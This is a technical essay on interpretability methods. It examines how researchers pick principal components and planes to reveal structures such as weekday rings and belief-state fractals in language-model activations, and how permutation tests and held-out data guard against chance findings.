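Meaning the model has already learned is the hardest source of variation to remove, because averaging doesn't remove it. Park and colleagues used this in an experiment with the seven days of the week, which Engels and colleagues had found arranged in a circle inside language models. Park's team placed the days on a ring in a shuffled order and gave Llama-3.1-8B randomly drawn pairs of neighbours from it, as in their experiment with a ring of ten fruits and vegetables.

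At layer 21, the first two components of the class means still show the days in their usual order, from Monday round to Sunday. The third and fourth show a ring in the shuffled order. Park and colleagues conclude that the new structure is present in the activations but doesn't dominate them. Plotting only PC1 and PC2 would have missed it.

At first, the model predicts that each day will be followed by one of its calendar neighbours. The probability it assigns to those neighbours falls quickly, then slowly, while the probability it assigns to neighbours in the shuffled ring rises. By the end, its predictions follow the new order, although the calendar order still accounts for the most variance at layer 21.

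### How a second ring could arise without the prompt

The ring in PC3 and PC4 may have a rival explanation that Park and colleagues do not discuss. Seven weekday means can form a ring in a shuffled order even if the model has been given no pairs. The calculation below shows this for an idealised week and does not use measurements from Llama.

A perfectly flat circle needs only two dimensions, but seven centred means can spread over six. Suppose the similarity of two days, measured as the dot product of their mean activations, depends only on how many days apart they are. Let $g_0$ be a day's similarity with itself, and $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ the similarities of days one, two and three apart. As with the ring of ten words, waves keep their shape. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. Multiplying the wave $x_k = \cos(2\pi mk/7)$ by the table of similarities gives the same wave times

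$$\lambda_m = g_0 + 2g_1\cos\frac{2\pi m}{7} + 2g_2\cos\frac{4\pi m}{7} + 2g_3\cos\frac{6\pi m}{7}.$$

The sine wave with the same $m$ has the same $\lambda_m$, and centring removes the constant wave. The remaining six components therefore form three pairs, called the harmonics of the week, with one, two and three cycles per week. In the plane of harmonic $m$, day $k$ is at the angle $2\pi mk/7$.

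For the second harmonic, each day is 103° further round the circle than the day before. Monday is at 0°, Tuesday at 103°, Wednesday at 206°, Thursday at 309° and Friday, after passing the full circle, at 51°. The order round the circle is therefore Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

If similarity halves with each extra day of distance, the four values are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, and the components are as follows.

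| Components | Cycles per week | Share of variance | Order round the ring | Neighbours are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1–PC2 | 1 | 60.6% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun | One day apart |
| PC3–PC4 | 2 | 22.7% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu | Three days apart |
| PC5–PC6 | 3 | 16.7% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed | Two days apart |

All three planes contain a perfect ring, and the only assumption is that nearby days are more alike. Lines joining days that are three apart form a seven-pointed star in PC1–PC2 and a plain ring in PC3–PC4. Park and colleagues describe this same change from a star to a ring.

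Weekday representations in real networks are less regular. In the clock experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart on the ring, where equal spacing would be about 51°. A contrast between working days and the weekend would also break the symmetry, and PC3 could capture only that contrast.

### Which order did the prompt use?

The rival explanation depends on the order of the days in the prompt, which the paper's text does not list. According to the text, Park and colleagues permuted the days at random, the links join days that are not neighbours in the calendar, and the links look like a star in the first two components.

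Seven words can be arranged on a ring in 360 ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. Only 23 of these arrangements never put consecutive days of the week next to each other. A random draw would produce one of the 23 about 6% of the time, so Park and colleagues may have discarded some draws or picked the order by hand. Two of the 23 are regular stars, one linking days that are three apart and the other linking days that are two apart.

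If every link spans three days, the prompt's ring is the second harmonic, so the plot of PC3 and PC4 alone is no evidence that the model learned anything from the prompt. If every link spans two days, the ring is the third harmonic, which would have to outrank the second to reach PC3 and PC4, and it does not in the example with halving similarities. For the other 21 orders, neither harmonic gives a clean ring. Seven of them have five three-day links and two two-day links, and would appear as a figure of eight in the second harmonic. Without knowing the order, we cannot tell from the plot whether a ring was learned or is a harmonic.

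Park and colleagues have other evidence that favours learning. They measured the Dirichlet energy of the shuffled ring separately in PC1–PC2 and PC3–PC4, for contexts of roughly 6 to 30 tokens, and report that the fall in energy occurs in PC3–PC4. A harmonic present from the start would not change as the model read more pairs. But they don't say whether they refitted the components at each length, and if they did, PC3–PC4 at 6 tokens may be a different plane from PC3–PC4 at 30. The means also become less noisy over this range, because each one averages about five times as many activations by the end. The drop in noise alone should lower the energy in PC1–PC2 as well, so the contrast between the planes is still some evidence for learning.

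The accuracy curve is weaker evidence on this point. It shows that the model learns the new links, but the model could do that by copying earlier pairs, whether or not its activations contain a ring.

### Telling a learned ring from a harmonic

The two explanations can both be partly right. If the links span three days, the second harmonic is the lowest-energy pattern on the prompt's graph, with an eigenvalue of 0.753, and the calendar ring is the highest-energy, with 3.802. If attention mixes each day's vector with those of its neighbours in the prompt, it weakens the calendar ring most and the second harmonic least.

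Replacing each vector with $1-t$ parts itself and $t$ parts the average of its two neighbours multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - t\lambda/2$. With the starting shares in the table above, the calendar ring keeps the largest share as long as $t$ is below about 0.23. At $t = 0.1$, its share falls from 61% to 54%, while the second harmonic's share rises from 23% to 29%. The second harmonic's ring in PC3–PC4 looks the same before and after, and only its size relative to the rest shows that the model used the prompt.

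A control therefore has to measure the plane's variance as well as look at its shape. It could run as follows.

1. Fit the components to long prompts that contain the shuffled ring, and keep the plane of PC3 and PC4 fixed from then on.
2. Give the model the days with no ring to learn, for instance in lists of equal length that draw pairs evenly from all 21 possible pairs. Project the means from these lists onto the fixed plane.
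3. Compute the energy of the prompt's links in that plane, normalised as Lepori and colleagues do. A perfect ring in the prompt's order scores 0.11, and unrelated points score about 0.33. A score near 0.11 without any ring in the prompt would mean that the shape was there already.
4. Repeat the projection for fresh prompts with the shuffled ring at increasing lengths, and record both the variance in the plane and its share of the total.

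If the harmonic does not change, the last step should produce a flat line. If the model adds a new ring to the stream, both the variance and its share should grow. If the model only mixes neighbours, the share should grow while the variance shrinks slightly, from 22.7 to 21.0 in the example with $t = 0.1$. In that case, an analyst who recorded only the raw variance would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing.

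A simpler control is to change the order of the days. In the order Monday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, and back to Monday, three pairs of neighbors are two calendar days apart and four are three days apart. This order scores 0.29 in the plane of the second harmonic, close to the score for unrelated points. If PC3 and PC4 still show a ring in this order, the harmonics cannot account for it. The ring may look slightly distorted even if the model has learned it perfectly, because scores on different components are always uncorrelated and about 7% of this arrangement overlaps with the calendar ring in PC1 and PC2.

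## How do analysts pick the components to plot?

A plot of PC1 and PC2 misses any structure that falls in lower-ranked components because other sources of variation are stronger. Analysts can choose components in several other ways, which differ in how much they rely on the structure the analyst expects to find. Relying on it more makes a real structure easier to find, but it also makes the plot weaker evidence unless the analyst checks the chosen components on data not used to choose them.

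| Selection rule | What it takes from the expected answer |
|---|---|
| Plot the top two components | Nothing |
| Keep components above a noise threshold | Nothing |
| Look through pairs until the shape appears | What the shape looks like |
| Rank components by how well they predict labels | The label of each activation |
| Remove nuisance directions first | Which differences matter |
| Run PCA on a group of sparse-autoencoder features | Which group to show, and often the shape |
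| Fit a regression to the expected coordinates | The position of every point |

### Plotting the top two

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) plotted the first two principal components of the activations at the day's name in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The prompts covered every day of the week and every duration from one to seven days. At many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days form a ring in these plots.

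There is no ring at other layers. Some plots also contain lines, which come mostly from the number of days. This number appears before "Monday" in the prompt, so the activation at "Monday" can include it, and the top components can reflect the number as well as the weekday.

The rule determines which components to plot but not which layer. For their main figure, Engels and colleagues picked layer 30 of Mistral for the weekdays task and layer 5 of Llama for a similar task with months. Their appendix shows all 32 layers of both models for both tasks, so readers can count how many of the 128 plots lack a ring.

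### Keeping components above a noise threshold

Another approach is to ask how many components contain more than noise. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues of the data with those of data that have no real correlations. A common version uses shuffled data:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every coordinate keeps its variance but loses its relation to the others.
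3. Compute the eigenvalues again, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Starting from PC1, keep each component whose eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank.

Parallel analysis gives the number of components to keep but doesn't identify which two to plot. A component that reflects vector length or token position can pass the threshold as easily as one that reflects the structure under test. Parallel analysis can also discard a real structure. In the idealised week of the previous section, PC1 and PC2 each explain 30% of the variance among the seven means, and PC3 and PC4 each explain 11%. If the differences between days are spread over thousands of coordinates, shuffling leaves six components with shares of about 17% each. The analysis would keep PC1 and PC2 and drop PC3 and PC4, the pair in which Park and colleagues found their shuffled ring. The shares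 have to add up to 100%, so two large components can push the others below the threshold even when there is no noise.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The Geometry of Concepts*, but to describe their data rather than to choose a plot. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. They compared the eigenvalues of the feature directions for the language model Gemma-2-2b with those of Gaussian noise that is equally wide in all directions. The real eigenvalues fell off roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. At layer 12, the first eigenvalue is therefore about nine times the hundredth. A smooth decline like this has no gap that would separate structure from noise.

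A simpler threshold keeps as many components as it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) used a 95% threshold to test whether transformers track independent processes separately. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences that combined five independent random processes, each of which takes two dimensions to track. A network that tracked the processes separately would need 10 components to reach 95%, and one that tracked every combination of their states would need 135. During training, the number fell to about 10. This count doesn't depend on anyone choosing a plane, but it doesn't show what the ten components encode, so the researchers also fitted a regression for each process.

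### Looking through pairs until the shape appears

An analyst can also plot PC1 against PC2, then PC2 against PC3, and so on, and stop when the expected shape appears. Engels and colleagues searched this way on a large scale for structures that need more than one dimension. They divided the sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 and Mistral into groups and looked at principal components of each group's contribution to the activations. They inspected roughly 500 groups by eye for GPT-2, using the first four components, and roughly 2,000 for Mistral.

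Engels and colleagues published the planes where the circle is clearest. For GPT-2, these are PC2 and PC3 for weekdays and months, and PC3 and PC4 for the years of the 20th century. Four components make six pairs, so 500 groups give up to 3,000 planes. A search that large may find some shapes by chance, but Engels and colleagues report how many groups they inspected.

### Ranking components by how well they predict labels

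If each activation has a known label, the analyst can train a classifier on different sets of components and plot a set that predicts the labels well. Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* with a five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. The network receives an image for 10 time steps, then the image and a digit label together for another 15. Training lowers the activity of each layer when the label matches the image and raises it when they don't match.

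For matching labels, the average activations trace a loop over time in PC1–3, starting and ending at low activity. The loop is similar across digits and separates them poorly. To find components that separate the digits better, Smith and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the digit from each set of three neighbouring components (PC1–3, PC2–4, and so on). PC4–6 gave high accuracy, so they plotted those components, and the digits separate in that plot. They also describe components up to about PC10 as rich in label information, so PC4–6 was not the only reasonable choice. Beyond PC20, accuracy fell to chance.

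The researchers chose PC4–6 because these components separate the digits, so the plot is not independent evidence that the digits separate. High classification accuracy is also weak evidence of how the classes are arranged. If the activations for the seven weekdays form seven tight clusters, a classifier can name every day correctly whether the clusters lie on a ring in calendar order, on a ring in another order, or in no pattern. An analyst who chooses components only by how well they distinguish the days has not used the calendar order, so finding that order in the plot is still informative.

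### Removing nuisance directions first

An analyst can remove nuisance variation and look again, instead of skipping the components that encode it. Li and colleagues needed to do this because their first search for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b found mostly noise. If the model has one direction for "capital of", the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern, and the four words should form a parallelogram.

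Word length is one reason the parallelogram is distorted. In the earliest layer, the first principal component of the differences between paired words mainly follows the difference in length between their last tokens, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). They grouped word pairs by relation, so that all country–capital pairs were in one group. LDA then finds the directions $a$ that maximise

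$$\frac{a^\top S_B\, a}{a^\top S_W\, a},$$

where $S_B$ is the covariance between groups and $S_W$ is the covariance within groups. Unlike PCA, LDA gives a low rank to a direction with a large spread if most of that spread is within groups. After the projection, pairs with the same relation formed much tighter groups, and quadruples such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came closer to parallelograms.

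In the three-coordinate example, PCA on the means of three occurrences per word left the ordering third. LDA, with each word as a group, ranks directions by the ratio of the variance between word means to the variance within words. The two nuisance coordinates vary only between occurrences, so averaging three occurrences leaves a third of their variance and gives each a ratio of about ⅓. The ordering has variance 1 between words and, say, 0.1 between occurrences of the same word, so its ratio is about 10 and LDA puts it first.

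Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) treats everything that varies within a group as noise, including differences that might matter. Li and colleagues define distractors as features unrelated to meaning, but they could not always tell what the distractors encoded. LDA can also separate randomly labelled groups when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so the analyst has to check the directions on word pairs left out of the fit.

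### Isolating a group of sparse-autoencoder features

An analyst can use a sparse autoencoder to remove most of the variation unrelated to the expected structure before running PCA. She takes a group of related features, sums only their contributions to each activation, and runs PCA on the sums. She doesn't need to know the expected structure to form the groups, but she uses it to choose which group to show.

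Engels and colleagues explain why grouping a sparse autoencoder's features by direction should put a whole circle in one group. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Two features could describe a circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, so the autoencoder does better with many features spaced around the circle, each active only on a short arc. Neighbouring features point in similar directions, so they should be grouped together. In a test on artificial data with two separate circles, the method recovered both almost exactly.

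For GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 groups. Mistral's autoencoder has 65,536 features per layer, too many for the same sorting method, so they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set of features as a group. This produced about 2,700 groups at layer 8. A much lower cutoff puts the weekday features in one huge group with many others, and a much higher one splits them up, but a range of values in between works.

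Both models have a ring of weekdays and a ring of months, each in calendar order. The rings appear in PC2 and PC3. PC1 in these groups measures how strongly the features respond, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. These positions are good evidence because the search was for circles and did not require extra words to fall in sensible places.

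### Testing whether the ring needs two dimensions

Two unrelated features can also span a plane. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two simpler parts that are either independent or a mixture. Independent parts are statistically unrelated, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. Parts in a mixture are never active together, as with separate features for different breeds of dog.

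They measure each possibility with a number. The separability index is

$$S = \min_\theta I(a_\theta; b_\theta),$$

where $a_\theta$ and $b_\theta$ are the two coordinates after a rotation by $\theta$, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, $S$ is zero. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line:

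$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,c} P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a point in the plane, $v$ and $c$ set the line, and $\epsilon = 0.1$ sets the width of the band. A high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$ suggest that the feature needs both dimensions.

GPT-2's weekday ring scored $S = 0.95$ bits and $M_\epsilon = 0.475$. A typical group has a lower $S$ and a higher $M_\epsilon$. Engels and colleagues scored all 1,000 groups, averaging the scores over PC1–2, PC2–3, PC3–4 and PC4–5. Ranking the groups by $(1 - M_\epsilon)S$ put weekdays 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the two scores put weekdays 8th and years 12th, but months 105th. The automatic search would therefore have flagged the weekdays without anyone looking for a circle, but the months' rank depends more on the formula.

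The scores measure only how points are distributed, not what the model does with them. Engels and colleagues also don't know why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points to a possible reason. It reports that sparse autoencoders split curved structures among many local, partly redundant features instead of capturing them as coherent subspaces. A group of features may then contain only part of a structure, and a poor grouping could hide the rest.

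### Moving a day around the ring

Engels and colleagues next changed the ring while a model was running and checked its answers to the date problems. Mistral gets 31 of the 49 weekday problems right, and Llama gets 29. Of the 144 month problems, Mistral gets 125 right and Llama gets 143. GPT-2 has both rings but gets only 8 weekday and 10 month problems right, so finding a ring does not show that a model can calculate with it.

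The intervention works as follows.

1. Reduce the activations at the day's name to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five coordinates to a circle, where day $k$ should lie at $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$.
3. Move the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts.
4. Subtract the model's score for the new day's answer from its score for the original answer. A negative result means that the model now prefers the new answer.

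In early layers of both models, moving the point on the circle had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. Moving the point also usually worked better than swapping all five components, but that comparison is uneven. The swap left the rest of the old activation in place, where it could still carry the old day, while the circle intervention replaced it with an average.

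The fitted circle relies on the calendar order, so Engels and colleagues also tried the plane from the sparse-autoencoder group, though they still used the labels to place the days within it. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted to the five components. With the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03 and so no longer worked. The autoencoder's plane may therefore be more stable, though this result comes from one task in one model.

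A further test at layer 5 of Mistral moved the activation to many angles and distances from the centre, including points where no day normally lies. The predicted day changed with the angle. Another test fitted the top two components to the weekdays alone, then projected phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto their plane. The early version moved towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday. The components could not have been chosen to fit these phrases, so the phrases' positions are a real test of the ring.

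### Fitting a regression to the expected coordinates

If theory gives a position for every point, the analyst can skip principal components and look directly for a plane with that layout. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this for a very distinctive layout in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024).

They trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its current state with probability 0.85, or either of the other two tokens with probability 0.075 each.

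The transformer sees only the tokens. To predict the next one as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is the belief state, $\eta$. After a token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

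Before any token, the belief about Mess3's state gives each of the three states a probability of ⅓. After an A, the probabilities are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A raises the first state's probability to 97.5%, while a B instead gives 36%, 59% and 5%. Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The next token makes smaller copies inside those copies, and repeating this produces a fractal.

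Shai and colleagues calculated the belief for each input and fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activation $a$ to the belief $b$:

$$\min_{W,c} \sum_i \|b_i - (Wa_i + c)\|^2.$$

The transformer had four layers and 64 numbers per activation. In the last layer, the regression found a plane where the activations form the predicted fractal, including much of its fine detail.

### Controls for the fractal

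A regression can fit almost any layout if it has few enough points, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. Shai and colleagues ran three kinds of control. They fitted the regression on a random 20% of the inputs and found the fractal in the other 80%, with a similar error. They repeated the fit at different stages of training and saw the fractal emerge gradually as predictions improved. Finally, they assigned the same set of beliefs to the wrong inputs. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations contain no information about their targets.

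These controls rule out the possibility that the regression alone produces the fractal, but they don't show whether the network tracks beliefs or only next-token probabilities. In Mess3, a linear map that can recover one can also recover the other, because the probability that the next token is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the belief in the first state, and the same formula links the other states and tokens.

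Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the fitted points followed distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). This is better evidence that the activations represent beliefs, but the regression worked only on the activations of all layers joined together and failed on each layer alone. Joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs to fit with, and the mismatched-belief control they report is for Mess3, not RRXOR.

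Good prediction alone does not guarantee the linear layout. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear map of beliefs. They did not intervene on the activations, so their results show that the beliefs are present, but not that the network uses them.

A regression plot also doesn't show how prominent a structure is. The fit rescales the activations to match the target, so a ring that accounts for 0.1% of the variance can fill the plot as well as one that accounts for 50%. Reporting how much variance the fitted plane explains would let readers distinguish the two cases.

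### Belief states in larger models

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that a transformer could build this layout by using attention to move information within the triangle of beliefs. The larger question was whether language models never trained on such processes would form the same geometry.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters of plain text generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, without explaining the process. After 15,000 letters, once predictions had settled, they fitted a regression from activations to beliefs on 1,000 positions and tested it on another 4,000.

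Testing on separate positions is essential because an activation in Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096 numbers, so a regression on 1,000 positions can match any targets perfectly. On the positions left out, the best layer still explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the beliefs, depending on the model and process. It explained very little when the beliefs were mismatched or random. Balcells and colleagues also designed three new families of processes in which next-token probabilities do not determine the beliefs. In those families, the activations carried information about the beliefs beyond the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, as expected, they did not.

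The fitted plane may still contain something more general than one process's beliefs. A regression could often recover a related process's beliefs from the same activations better than the similarity between the two processes would predict. Balcells and colleagues take this as a sign of some information common to a whole family of processes. They also found that writing an unrelated belief into the fitted subspace made the model's predictions much worse, while their other interventions there left them about as accurate as the unmodified model's.

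Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so there are no expected coordinates to fit. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents by grouping features, much as Engels and colleagues did for rings, and found 13 candidate groups. Features can cover such a shape even when positions inside it predict nothing beyond what a single feature predicts, so the paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

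*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) generates text around a hidden variable with eight known states and trains a small transformer on that text. It distinguishes the geometry of beliefs, where each point is a set of probabilities (as in the Mess3 fractal), from the geometry of concepts, where each point is one of the states (as in the weekday ring). Evidence that a model represents one is therefore not necessarily evidence that it represents the other.

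## How often would a search find the expected shape by chance?

An analyst who looks through enough planes will eventually find one where unrelated points fall in the expected order. The number of planes needed depends mainly on the number of points. The calculation below uses the days of the week as an illustration and does not come from any of the studies.

### Counting weekday rings

Suppose an analyst has the mean activation for each day of the week and counts a plane as showing a ring if the days go around the centre in calendar order, starting from any day and in either direction. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven days can be arranged around a ring in 6!/2 = 360 orders. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, all 360 are equally likely, so any one plane has a 1/360 chance of showing the calendar order.

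With 15 planes per layer, the expected number of exact matches is 15/360 (about 0.04) per layer, or about 1.3 across 32 layers. An analyst who looks at all 480 planes should therefore expect to find a ring even if the activations contain no information about the calendar. If she also tries three context windows and two ways of scaling, the expected number rises to 8.

Ten words are much safer. A ring of ten has 9!/2 = 181,440 orders, while nine components make only 36 planes, so the search should find one exact match in every 5,040 layers. Accepting approximate rings raises the rate for both:

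| What the analyst accepts | Seven days, one layer | Seven days, 32 layers | Ten words, one layer | Ten words, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact order | 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| Also two neighbours swapped | 0.33 | 11 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| Also any one item out of place | 1.2 | 39 | 0.014 | 0.45 |

These numbers are based only on the order of the points. An analyst who also wants the points evenly spaced and equally far from the centre will accept fewer planes. Someone judging by eye might be stricter about roundness in one plot than in the next, and then nobody can calculate the rate of chance matches.

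### From the expected number to a probability

Each plane adds 1/360 to the expected number of matches, whether or not the planes resemble each other, so 480 planes give an average of 1.3 matches. The probability of finding at least one match depends on how similar the planes are. If all 480 were independent, a search would find a match 74% of the time. But neighbouring layers of a transformer share most of the residual stream, so they often show the same points in much the same arrangement. If all 32 layers were identical, a match in one would be a match in all of them. A search would then find a match only about 4% of the time, but it would find at least 32 when it did, so the average would still be 1.3.

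For shuffled labels, the exact probability lies between these extremes. The seven points stay fixed while the labels move, so each shuffle places the days in calendar order along one of 360 possible routes round the points. The search succeeds if some plane shows that route. The probability of success is therefore the number of different routes among the planes, divided by 360. If the 480 planes show 90 different routes, the probability is 25%. To keep it at or below 5%, the planes can show at most 18 different routes in total, and a search of just two layers could exceed that.

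### A regression can fit any layout

An analyst who looks through principal components can choose only from a fixed list of planes. The regression to the expected coordinates described earlier can use any plane, so with few enough points it always finds the expected shape.

Take $n$ class means $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and any target positions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in a plane. The regression needs a matrix $W$ and a constant $c$ such that $Wh_i + c = y_i$ for every $i$. Subtracting the last equation from the others removes the constant:

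$$W(h_i - h_n) = y_i - y_n, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n-1.$$

If the activations have at least $n-1$ dimensions and the means are in general position, the $n-1$ differences on the left are linearly independent. A linear map can send linearly independent vectors anywhere, so an exact solution exists for every set of targets. With seven weekday means and 4,096 dimensions, the analyst can put the days on a ring in calendar order, on a ring in alphabetical order or in any other arrangement. A perfect fit on the fitted points is therefore not evidence that the activations have the expected structure.

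Even after the activations are reduced to a few components, a regression can still fit much of the expected shape by chance. If the targets are shuffled among the $n$ means, a regression on $k$ components explains $k/(n-1)$ of their variance on average. For seven days, two components would explain a third of the variance and five would explain five sixths.

The same problem affects searches for clusters or other striking distributions. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies Gaussian data with no structure as the number of dimensions $p$ and the number of points $n$ both grow. If $p/n$ grows without limit, then for any chosen distribution, some projection of the data approximates it. If $p/n$ approaches a positive constant, projections can approximate only some non-Gaussian distributions, and if it approaches zero, every projection looks Gaussian. Seven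 means in 4,096 dimensions give a ratio of 585, and a thousand individual activations give about 4, but these results hold in the limit and are only a rough guide for samples this small.

A randomly chosen projection is much less likely to mislead than one found by searching. *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Meckes, 2009) builds on Diaconis and Freedman's result that most one-dimensional projections of large, high-dimensional data sets look approximately Gaussian. Misleading projections are rare, and an analyst finds them because she is searching for them. Restricting the search to pairs of components removes most of her freedom to choose a projection, but *Projection Pursuit*, an introduction to such searches, points out that obvious structure in ten-dimensional data may appear in none of the 45 pairwise plots.

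### Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

A permutation test measures how often the analyst's own search succeeds when the labels mean nothing. For a ring, it could run as follows.

1. Write down the whole search, including the layers, windows, scalings and planes, and a score for how closely a plane matches the expected ring.
2. Run the search with the real labels and record the best score, $T$.
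3. Shuffle the labels among the class means, using the same shuffle at every layer so that related layers stay related.
4. Run the whole search again and record its best score, $T_b$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $B$ shuffles and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the study of neural networks, gives this formula and explains that adding 1 to the numerator and denominator controls the false-positive rate for any number of shuffles $B$. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

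Step 4 has to repeat every choice that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) sorted 75 social roles into five levels, from micro to macro, and built an axis in activation space from the difference between the roles at the two ends. The evidence that the roles lay in order along this axis was strong when the study shuffled the labels but kept the axis fixed. It was weaker when the study rebuilt the axis for each shuffle, because an axis built to separate two groups will partly separate random groups too.

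The test also depends on what the analyst shuffles. If she shuffles the seven day names among the seven means, the principal components don't change, so she only has to rescore the planes. (*Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) relies on the same property when it shuffles the words of a text to study their order.) If she instead shuffles the names of individual activations before averaging, every mean becomes a mixture of all seven days, and the components of the means reflect little but noise. A plane that beats this second test shows only that the model's activations differ between words.

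A shuffle can also destroy more than the structure being tested. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the six leading directions of models from different families, compared with 0.025 after the words were shuffled. Randomising only the direction of each word's displacement, while keeping its size, gave an overlap of 0.636. This stricter null model left only about 9% of the original overlap unexplained.

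For weekdays, a successful permutation test shows that the activations are related to the calendar, but not how. The relation may only be that nearby days have similar activations, which was enough to produce a ring in the idealised week.

Having few items also limits how small the $p$-value can be. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), three labels allowed only six assignments, so the $p$-value could not have been below 1/6. With seven days, the minimum is 1/360, but a search can reach it only if the score measures roundness and spacing as well as order. If the score records only whether the order is right, every accidental match in the 480 planes ties with the real one.

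### Choosing on one set and testing on another

An analyst can avoid the calculation by choosing a plane with one set of data and testing it on another. Using the same data for both is called circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated its effect with brain scans of people who judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant.

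The researchers selected the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task more than 90% of the time, and did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. They had not trained the classifier on the test runs, but they had used those runs to select the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for the task on the real scans. Accuracy for the kind of object on the real scans fell to about 75% but remained significant.

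Choosing a layer and a plane is the same kind of selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, though they did not think the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

The procedure for a ring has three steps.

1. Split the data by whole prompts or documents, since activations from the same text are not independent.
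2. Search the first set as freely as desired, then write down the layer, the scaling and the exact directions of the chosen plane.
3. Project the second set onto those directions, without refitting them, and score the result once.

Gupta and colleagues split their data this way when they studied weekdays in ordinary web text. They fitted the weekday subspace to 16,879 excerpts and analysed another 32,799, with no document in both sets. An analyst with too little data to give up half can use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the analyst must redo the selection from scratch each time.

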